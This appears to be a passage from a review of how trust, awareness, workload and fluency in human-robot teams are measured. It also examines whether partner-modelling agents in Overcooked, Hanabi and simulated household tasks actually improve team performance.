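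Muir adapted her questions from research on trust between people. In experiments that she and Moray published in 1996, operators of a simulated milk-pasteurising plant rated their trust in a pump and monitored it more when they trusted it less. The questions are short enough to repeat after every trial. However, a single rating of the table-clearing arm's predictability would have to cover its handling of both bottles and glasses.

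The Jian scale, a trust questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury introduced in 2000, lists five statements that express distrust, then seven positive ones. *Common (good) practices measuring trust in HRI* (2023) notes that trust questionnaires sometimes raise concerns about validity and positive bias. The order of the statements could contribute to positive bias, because someone who has just denied that a robot is deceptive or harmful may find it easy to agree that it is reliable. Shuffling the statements would guard against this.

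Researchers often reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 into one score. Someone who is confident about the arm with bottles but wary of it with glasses might answer 6 to every statement, which gives a score of (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3. Someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout gets almost the same score, 4.0, although only the first person has a worry that a designer should ask about. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the scale on AI systems and found that the answers formed two separate factors, trust and distrust. They recommend measuring both.

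The Trust Perception Scale-HRI has 40 questions, with a 14-question version for repeated use. The answers are percentages, but their average is not an estimate of the robot's success rate, because some questions are about qualities such as friendliness. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) reports that the validation studies used undergraduates and a simulated task with a soldier and a robot, so the scale may not work as well for other people or for physical robots.

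Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust gives separate scores for trust in a robot's performance and trust in its moral qualities. Separate scores would suit a study like Jelínek and Fischer's, in which a robot's hostility significantly lowered only moral trust. People can also mark a word as not fitting the robot. This helps because people define the words in trust questionnaires differently and may find some questions ambiguous (Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, as reported by Webb and Hunt). But if half of the participants decide that "sincere" doesn't fit a robot arm, the average sincerity score includes only the other half's ratings.

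Many researchers don't use an established questionnaire. Of the studies reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% used custom questions and 20.6% used validated tools. Researchers also alter validated questionnaires. For *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues gave 30 students a 14-question version of the Trust Perception Scale in which "agree" stood for 61–80% of the time. Two questions asked whether the robot acts responsibly, so responsibility counted twice. Scores from an altered version like this aren't directly comparable with scores from the original.

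The same experiment shows that an average trust score can obscure large differences between individual ratings. A four-legged robot brought the students foam blocks for a wall, but failed on a later delivery. Average trust then fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100, while the rating for meeting the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41. After the robot apologised, average trust rose to 65.6, almost the same as at the start of the experiment. The students now rated the robot's warmth higher than at the start, but their ratings of its competence had only partly recovered. The decision to send the robot for more blocks should depend mainly on its competence.

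A questionnaire given only at the end can't show when trust changed. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people could move a trust slider at any time during ten trials of four grasps each. However, if someone doesn't move the slider, their trust may be steady or they may be too busy watching the robot.

### Awareness and workload

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), from 1988, tests what people know about a situation. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the displays and asks questions. At the table, they could cover the three parts of situation awareness:

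- What is happening: which objects are still on the table?
- What it means: why did the arm skip the can?
- What will happen next: which object will the arm reach for?

The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. This identifies people who feel well informed but are wrong. However, the freeze interrupts the task, and a real robot can't always freeze safely. The method also depends on memory, so someone who doesn't remember the answer but could find it on the display in half a second gets no credit. A related technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the display visible and times the answer, but answering while the task continues adds to the person's workload.

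The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also choose which item in each possible pair of the six contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5.

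| Item | Rating (0–100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted average is 850 / 15 ≈ 57. Many researchers leave out the weights, which here gives an average of only 43, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which version each used. Both versions give a single score for the whole task. Ten quiet minutes and one frantic minute may therefore produce a moderate score, even though a supervisor is most likely to miss something during the frantic minute.

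### Fluency

Fluency is how well a person and a robot coordinate their actions. Hoffman, in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019), set out four measures of it that a researcher can take from a video or a log. Suppose a person and a robot arm clear and wipe a table in 60 seconds. The person is active for 45 seconds and the arm for 40, including 30 seconds when both are active. Five times, one finishes a step and the other starts one second later.

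| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's idle time | 15 / 60 | 25% |
| Robot's idle time | 20 / 60 | 33% |
| Concurrent activity | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Functional delay | 5 / 60 | 8% |

These measures match people's own sense of fluency only weakly. Fifteen seconds of idle time could be one welcome rest or 15 irritating one-second hesitations. Someone who keeps working while dodging the robot's arm adds to concurrent activity, but probably wouldn't call the teamwork fluent. Researchers therefore also ask people how fluent the work felt.

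Idle time is especially misleading when a person's job is to supervise. Someone who stands still and watches the arm approach a glass may count as idle. Giving them plates to stack would reduce this idle time and make the design look more fluent, but the person could then be slower to stop the arm.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

Trust questionnaires don't reliably predict when people will let a robot act. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low.

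Trust and reliance may still be closely linked within each person. Suppose one person's trust in the arm rises from 40 to 60 out of 100, and the share of glasses they leave to it rises from 50% to 70%. Another person's trust rises from 70 to 90, and their share rises from 40% to 60%. Both rely on the arm more as their trust grows, but the person who reports more trust relies on it less, both before and after the rise. The two may use the trust scale differently, or one may mind broken glass more.

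Trust scores also don't always reflect differences in how people respond to robots. People gave Chen and colleagues' two table-clearing robots similar trust scores but stopped one of them far more often. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, average trust fell from 65.2 after the first task to 61.0 after the second, and both tasks included a failure. Over the same period, the share of students willing to give the robot another chance fell from 90% to 63%. Because this was a yes-or-no choice, a small loss of trust could have changed many answers.

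People may also rely on a robot that they distrust. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes online experiments in which people could choose to follow a robot through a maze. When a fast exit earned a bonus of up to $1, people who had followed a bad guide reported less trust but often followed it again in the next maze. Some explained that following it was better than having no guidance. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency in which a simulated character could die, the share of people who chose to follow the robot fell by about half after a failure, roughly in line with reported trust.

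### The emergency evacuation study

The best-known study to measure trust through behaviour is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the marked doorway they had come in through.

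In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The researchers then tested 16 more people using other robot failures. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. A few followed it even when it pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

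The groups were so small that even if nobody out of 13 refused to follow a faulty robot, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%. More seriously, following the robot may not have shown trust. When the researchers asked people whether they had trusted the robot, 81% answered that following it meant they had. Wagner, Robinette and Howard suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done. Many hadn't noticed the exit sign, and several dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment. Those who saw no other way out or no danger hadn't decided to accept a risk when they followed the robot.

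Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Than Trust* that asking people about trust may itself have suggested the answer, so they asked why people would comply with a robot. In one online study of 50 people, 94% said they would follow an unfamiliar robot in a fire, often because they wouldn't know where else to go. Only 26% said they would hand a robot their identity document. The researchers think the document request is a better test of trust because people feel both that there is a risk and that they have a choice. However, the participants only imagined these situations, and people in a real fire may not act as they predicted.

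Later work supports the finding that people follow robots out of buildings. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 people in several versions of a surprise alarm, and 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. That figure combines all the versions, so it doesn't show how much an earlier failure matters. A crowd may have more influence than a robot. In the simulation in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a group running to another exit.

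The evacuation study is therefore weak evidence about trust as an attitude, but stronger evidence about reliance. People followed a faulty robot, which is worrying for designers of evacuation robots whether or not those people trusted it.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers also measure trust by counting how often people intervene. This count can show how much someone relies on a robot, but not whether they rely on it at the right times. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the amount and the timing of reliance separately.

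Suppose two supervisors each watch an arm attempt to lift 100 wine glasses, and 20 of the attempts would fail. Each supervisor intervenes 23 times. A hit is stopping an attempt that would have failed, and a false alarm is stopping one that would have succeeded. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ (read "d-prime") of 0 means that the person stops good and bad attempts equally often. A second quantity,

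c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

measures how reluctant they are to intervene at all.

| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped, out of 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Successes stopped, out of 80 | 8 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| d′ | 0.674 + 1.282 = 1.96 | −0.674 + 0.755 = 0.08 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Team's score | 171 | 51 |

Both supervisors intervened equally often, but the first can tell when the arm is about to fail and the second is almost guessing. The scores use the usual 3 points for a success and −9 for a breakage. Without a supervisor, the arm would have scored 80 × 3 − 20 × 9 = 60, so the second supervisor's interventions made the result slightly worse.

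The two numbers also help in choosing a remedy. Someone with a low d′ needs better information, such as a display that shows which glasses are wet, while someone with a good d′ who intervenes too rarely or too often may need to know more about the penalties. Knowing more about the penalties would help the first supervisor little. With the same d′, the best possible threshold would mean stopping about 26 attempts and would add roughly one point.

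The same calculation can show whether a display improves judgement or just encourages agreement. If rejecting a wrong plan counts as a hit, the average rates in Mercado and colleagues' experiment give a d′ of about 0.8 with the basic display and 2.1 with the fullest one. c changed much less, so the fullest display mainly helped people tell right plans from wrong ones.

To use this method, a researcher has to know how each stopped attempt would have ended. That is easy with a simulation or scripted failures, but when a person stops a real arm, nobody finds out whether it would have dropped the glass. The method also needs enough failures, since with 20 the margin of error on each d′ above is about ±0.7. If the arm failed only once in 100 attempts, collecting 20 failures would take about 2,000 attempts.

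### Live measures

Webb and Hunt suggest recording signs of trust during a mission, including interventions, synchronised movement, how quickly people make decisions, where they look, and their brain, heart and skin activity.

Such signals respond to much more than trust. Webb and Hunt write that people's eyes may fixate for longer when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain, which are nearly opposite states. They cite research suggesting that people who trust an agent more have a smaller rise in heart rate when it is involved in an accident, but this signal would come too late to prevent the accident. They also propose using heart rate to judge how dangerous the surroundings are. A firefighter's heart rate could rise because they doubt the robot, face a fire or climb stairs, and the system would have to identify the cause.

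Webb and Hunt accept that body sensors are unlikely to be available to teams that form in an emergency. For future experiments, they are considering asking people to choose between doing a small task themselves and delegating it to the robot. This would measure reliance directly, so researchers would not have to infer it from pulse or gaze.

Interaction logs can also help researchers interpret trust scores, for example by showing whether people were able to talk to the robot they rated. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people solve puzzles with a small talking robot that ran without a human operator. One version offered encouragement and help when people seemed to struggle, while the other mostly waited for them to ask. The logs showed five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. Among the other 24 people, trust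 averaged 77 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 59 with the other, although puzzle accuracy did not differ significantly. With all 29 included, the estimated effect on trust fell from about 13 points to 7 and could have been zero.

### How the design of a study affects its results

Researchers often show people a video or simulation instead of a real robot because it is cheaper and safer. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), participants rated their trust first from a still picture of the robot and then from a video. Such studies can be misleading. In an online version of the office evacuation, people were much less likely to follow a robot that had taken a roundabout route earlier, but in the real building they followed it anyway. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of real danger may explain the difference. *Using Virtual Reality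 to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) offers virtual reality as a compromise, but Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers still need to check simulation results with real robots in realistic settings.

Even experiments with real robots may put participants at little risk. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that studies often overlook vulnerability, although it is part of what trust means. Ethics rules rightly prevent researchers from endangering people, so a participant who lets a robot arm take a plastic glass may act differently at home with a real glass.

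A simulated person can take part in thousands of runs but may behave very differently from a real one, as Laidlaw and colleagues' reward-maximising players did. A robot that does well with such a partner may have learned to exploit habits that real people don't have.

Scripted failures and hidden operators give every participant the same experience and let researchers calculate d′. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), hidden operators drove two rovers, and half of the participants lost contact with the rovers for exactly three minutes. But a script can include only the failures that researchers thought of. Heron and Lau's robot misunderstood people in ways that no operator would have, and communication broke down in almost a quarter of exchanges even in the sessions that Heron and Lau kept for their main analysis.

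Students make up many of the samples, including most of the evacuation volunteers and all 30 people in Naderi and colleagues' experiment on construction work. The student results don't show whether building workers would forgive a robot less, because they know the problems a missing part causes on site, or more, because they may be used to unreliable machines.

The number of sessions matters because trust changes with experience. Naderi and colleagues found that people became less willing to give the robot another chance during a single two-hour visit, a drop they would have missed if they had stopped after one failure. Supervisors who work with a robot every day will see many more failures, as well as long periods without any, when their attention may drift.

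Researchers also have to choose whether each person tries every version of a robot (within subjects) or only one (between subjects). Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in how people use a scale. If someone's scores for two robots correlate at 0.5, a within-subjects study of 25 people is as precise as a between-subjects study of 100. But the first robot affects how people judge the second. Varying the order helps with this, but people who see both robots may still guess what the researcher hopes to find.

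Studies that measure the same people repeatedly also need a comparison group. All of Naderi and colleagues' participants received an apology after each failure. They then regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the other task. Some of that recovery might have happened without an apology, as people got over their annoyance. A group whose robot said nothing after failing would have shown how much of the recovery was due to the apology.

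## Do these models make human-robot teams perform better?

A robot can be quick, fluent and trusted even if its model of the person contributes nothing, so researchers have to compare agents with and without such a model on the same task. The trust-aware table-clearing arm did well in such a comparison, although a fixed rule to clear safe objects first might have done as well. Most of the other comparisons use two games, Overcooked and Hanabi, in which the person's partner is software rather than a robot.

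### Training with a model of people

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five small kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks have to get past each other in a narrow ring. In another, neither can serve a soup alone.

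Game-playing programs often learn by self-play, playing huge numbers of games with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players.

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. With the first, the team scores 8 if the partner responds well and 1 if they respond badly. With the second, it scores 7 or 3. If the partner responds well with probability q, the first plan's average score is 8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q and the second's is 7q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 4q. The first is better only when q is above two thirds. An agent that has only played with skilled copies of itself plans as if q were 1, so it picks the first plan even with a partner who responds badly half the time.

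To give an agent a better idea of its partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward, with this network as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another with a population of agents.

Sixty people recruited online each played with one of the three agents in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. In some cases it also did significantly better than a second person would have.

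In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agent usually expected traffic to go in one direction. If the person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model sometimes led and sometimes followed.

A wrong partner model can do harm, however. In simulation, the researchers paired a planner with an imitation of a human player. The planner did well when it was given the exact rule its partner followed, but it got stuck in loops when it was given a slightly different imitation of human play. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers had made both imitations choose a single action in each situation. The planner therefore could not represent doubt about what its partner would do, which may be part of why it couldn't recover.

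### Variety in place of human data

The 2019 result has another possible explanation. The imitated player was more erratic than a self-play agent, so it may have prepared its partner for a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they also suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating.

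*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent trained by Jha and colleagues (2025) coordinated effectively with people. The agent learned only by self-play, but across many computer-generated kitchens, with no human data and no explicit model of a partner.

Other researchers varied the training partners instead of the kitchens. In one method, fictitious co-play, an agent trains with many self-play agents, including half-trained versions that stand in for unskilled people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to have different habits from one another. When 25 people tried four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained with these partners beat the average score of people who played with a human expert (p = 0.045).

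But training partners with different skills and habits can still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. All the agent's training partners had pursued the highest score, so it had never trained with someone who wanted something else. A robot that infers goals from a list has the same weakness when the right goal is missing from the list.

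Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety when training an agent called CECP. They trained a population of partners across many kitchens, then trained CECP with those partners across many kitchens. CECP also learns to predict the next state of the game. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so CECP needs some model of the partner to predict it, although nobody specifies the model's form.

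Seventy-three people played with CECP and five other agents in two of the original kitchens. CECP had the highest average score in both, although it had trained in neither and four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. People also rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the others.

Some evidence suggests that CECP's partner model contributed. From the network's internal state, the researchers could tell better than chance whether its partner was an early, middle or late version of a trained agent. CECP also behaved differently with each. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it more often used another pot, where the onion would complete at least one soup. Scores fell when the researchers removed the prediction task, but they tested this only with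 software partners. The experiment with people therefore can't separate the benefit of prediction from that of varied training. It also didn't include an agent trained with a human model, so it doesn't show which of the two approaches works better.

A model like this is also hard for a supervisor to inspect, because its estimate of the partner's skill is inside the network, and reading it required a separately trained decoder.

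### Equal scores, unequal liking

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by building five stacks of cards in order, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in their partner's hand. A good player also works out why their partner gave a particular hint at that moment. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), the best rule-based agents averaged 15 points with people, and pairs of people on one website averaged 17.

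In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows handwritten rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to stop it from inventing private codes with copies of itself. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it as a partner.

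Participants' scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants preferred SmartBot in all seven direct comparisons of the agents' qualities, including trust, reliability and how well they understood the agent. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

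Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Other-Play's training assumes that its partner has trained in a similar way, and some versions still develop private codes, such as using a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card. An expert who reads hints by the usual conventions would misread that one. After the agent had ignored several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Comments also suggested that when people reported a low mental workload with Other-Play, which would normally count in its favour, it was often because they had given up on working with it.

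The study had 29 participants, most of them experienced, so it could have missed a modest difference in scores. The preference is harder to dismiss. A supervisor would have good reason to share it, because someone who can't follow a partner's reasoning can't tell a clever move from a mistake and so doesn't know when to intervene.

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), found that people don't dislike learned agents in general. In the study, 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Some of the highest ratings for teamwork went to learned agents that were trained by a method called off-belief learning and don't rely on a private code. The simplest of these acts only on the facts of the game and infers nothing from its partner's choices. The next assumes that its partner plays like the first, and so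 on.

Score was again a poor guide to what people thought. Its correlation with the teamwork rating was 0.35. Excluding an agent that moved at random, it was only 0.20, which means that score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The two agents that did best with a range of other software got low ratings from people, so a developer who tested only with software would have picked the wrong agents.

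Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered more. Participants could press a button to mark a move as questionable. When they pressed it after the agent had played a card, 43% of the time the agent already had enough information to rule that card out. Agents were also rated about 9 points lower for teamwork, on a scale out of 35, for each extra percentage point in how often they threw away a card that their information showed was playable. That figure is uncertain because no agent except the random one did this more than about 0.5% of the time, and with only eight agents, some other difference between them could be responsible.

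### Language models as partners

A large language model (LLM) can reason about a partner in words, but it may be too slow to keep up with one. ProAgent, a 2024 system, consults an LLM before every action. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026; not the CECP team) left ProAgent out of its experiment with people because of ProAgent's delays.

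Their own system, Co-π-tree, uses an LLM to write a short program before the game. One part of the program predicts what the partner will do, such as putting an onion in a pot after picking it up. The other part chooses the agent's action. The LLM revises the program over ten rounds of practice, and the finished program runs without the LLM. A person can read and change each rule, as they could with the plans of a BDI agent.

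The researchers also tested two simpler versions. In one, the LLM still wrote the prediction rules, but the agent didn't use them to choose its actions. The other had no prediction at all. The table shows each version's results with software partners in Overcooked, averaged over five kitchens and both starting positions.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Predicts the partner and acts on the prediction | 154 |
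| Writes prediction rules but doesn't act on them | 155 |
| No prediction | 145 |

Thinking about the partner while writing the program raised the score by about 10 points, or half a soup, per game. Acting on the prediction during the game did not raise the score on average; scores rose in two kitchens and fell in the other three.

With 20 volunteers, the order was different. The version that acted on its predictions had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and the version without prediction had the lowest, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. This is probably because people are easier to predict than software that behaves oddly. If a soup is ready and the person is holding a dish, they will probably serve it, so the agent can start on the next one. A prediction is useful only if it is right often enough, which depends on the partner as much as on the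 agent.

The volunteers were mostly new to the game, and the researchers measured only their scores. Given the Hanabi results, the volunteers may not have preferred the version that scored highest.

### Planning in whole houses

An Overcooked kitchen has one recipe and six possible moves, whereas *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM planners on household tasks in 60 simulated houses. The tasks can require things to happen in a certain order or place, and some include steps that only the person can do. The results concern robot planning but not physical robots, because the planner controls a simulated robot.

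When a real person worked with an LLM-controlled robot, the pair took 1.5 times as many steps as two people working together and 1.1 times as many as one person working alone, so by this measure people did better without the robot. The LLM planners coordinated poorly, lost track of progress on the task and often failed to recover from errors.

The number of steps doesn't measure the person's effort, and someone might gladly accept a slower job if the robot carried half the dishes. Language models have also improved a lot since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. The comparison with a person working alone is still worth copying, because most of the game experiments compare one agent with another and can't show whether the person needed a partner.

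### Can a language model predict how a robot looks to people?

A robot could also use an LLM to predict how an observer will interpret its behaviour. Before moving, it could check whether the observer would be able to tell from its path that it was heading for the glass. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tested this idea in *Theory of Mind Abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. The LLMs read a description of a situation and a robot's plan, and judged whether a person watching would find the behaviour expected, clear about its goal, predictable or deliberately obscure.

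The models did very well on the original descriptions, and a study with people confirmed that human observers could answer the same questions correctly. But trivial or irrelevant changes to the descriptions made the models' answers unreliable. A person's view of a robot's movement doesn't depend on how someone describes it, so the answers of a model that stands in for that person shouldn't either.

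A designer who wants to use an LLM this way can describe the same scene in several ways and see whether the verdict changes. A change would be a good reason to distrust the verdict, but consistency would be weaker evidence that it is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake, as Du and colleagues found when they ran one several times on the same kitchen videos.

### A robot that responds to the person's mood

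Heron and Lau's 2026 experiment is one of the few to test a partner model on a physical robot. The responsive version of their talking robot was meant to estimate from people's speech whether they were engaged or frustrated, and to adapt its help accordingly. The other version mostly waited for questions.

In the first puzzle, people had to ask the robot yes-or-no questions to identify a suspect among 24. Nine of 14 succeeded with the responsive robot, compared with 3 of 10 with the other (p = 0.10). In the second puzzle, where the robot's help was optional, neither robot had a consistent advantage. Overall accuracy was similar, at 66% and 60%, but trust clearly differed. On a second trust questionnaire, about how the interaction felt, people gave the responsive robot 67 out of 100 and the other 39.

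The robot's estimate of people's moods probably didn't produce that difference. The responsive robot offered encouragement in 36% of exchanges, about 12 times per session, but detected frustration less than once per session on average. It also reasoned aloud three times as often as the other robot and said "we" and "let's" more. People might have trusted a robot just as much if it had encouraged everyone at regular intervals, with no model of their mood, but the study didn't include one. The assignment to robots also wasn't fully random, because people who replaced absentees took whichever session came next.

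As with displays that mainly make people more inclined to agree, a rise in trust without better performance may not help the team.

### Better than the better one alone

A partner model can improve a team's performance and still leave the team worse than one of its members working alone. Suppose a person spots 80% of wet glasses, the arm's camera spots 90%, and the two together spot 86%. The person does better with the robot than without it, but the camera alone does better than both together.

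Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations fell short of the better one when the task was making decisions, and did better when it was creating something. They also tended to outperform the better one when that was the person, and to underperform it when that was the AI.

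Most of these experiments involved software that advises people on decisions, so their results apply more to a supervisor's judgement than to physical teamwork. The average loss suggests that people often fail to recognise when the AI is right and they are wrong. The analysis measures only performance, but it may be worth accepting a slightly lower average to keep a person who can stop a rare, serious mistake or who is accountable for the result.

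Many physical tasks also can't be done by the human or the robot alone, so the team can't be compared with the better of the two working alone. In one Overcooked kitchen, for example, neither cook can serve a soup without the other. Only their coordination can be evaluated in such tasks, and this is where a partner model can help most.

### When a partner model is worth building

The case for using a partner model is strongest when people behave differently from copies of the agent, and when the person and the agent can get in each other's way. Both conditions held in the ring-shaped kitchen, where an agent trained on a crude imitation of people outscored one that had never encountered human play. Co-π-tree's results add a third condition, that the partner is predictable enough for the agent to act on its guesses about what they will do.

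A simpler agent can do as well when partners can already predict each other from shared conventions, as with SmartBot's rules. Varied training can also replace an explicit partner model, as it did for Jha and colleagues' self-play agent. A designer should therefore try handwritten rules and varied training before collecting human data, and keep the partner model only if it performs better than both with real people. This comparison needs real people because agents ranked differently with software partners than with people in both Hanabi and the Co-π-tree experiments.

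Scores and people's preferences matched for CECP but not in Hanabi, so a test needs to measure both. If people dislike a high-scoring agent because they can't follow its choices, making those choices easier to understand may be more useful than raising its score further.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to supervised robots. In Overcooked and Hanabi, the person can't stop their partner, a bad move only loses points, and a session lasts minutes. The problem extends beyond games. Chen, Yoon and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, most of them done in laboratories. None of the game scores measures whether a person would notice in time that a robot was about to drop a wine glass, so an agent that coordinates well in Overcooked may still be hard to supervise.
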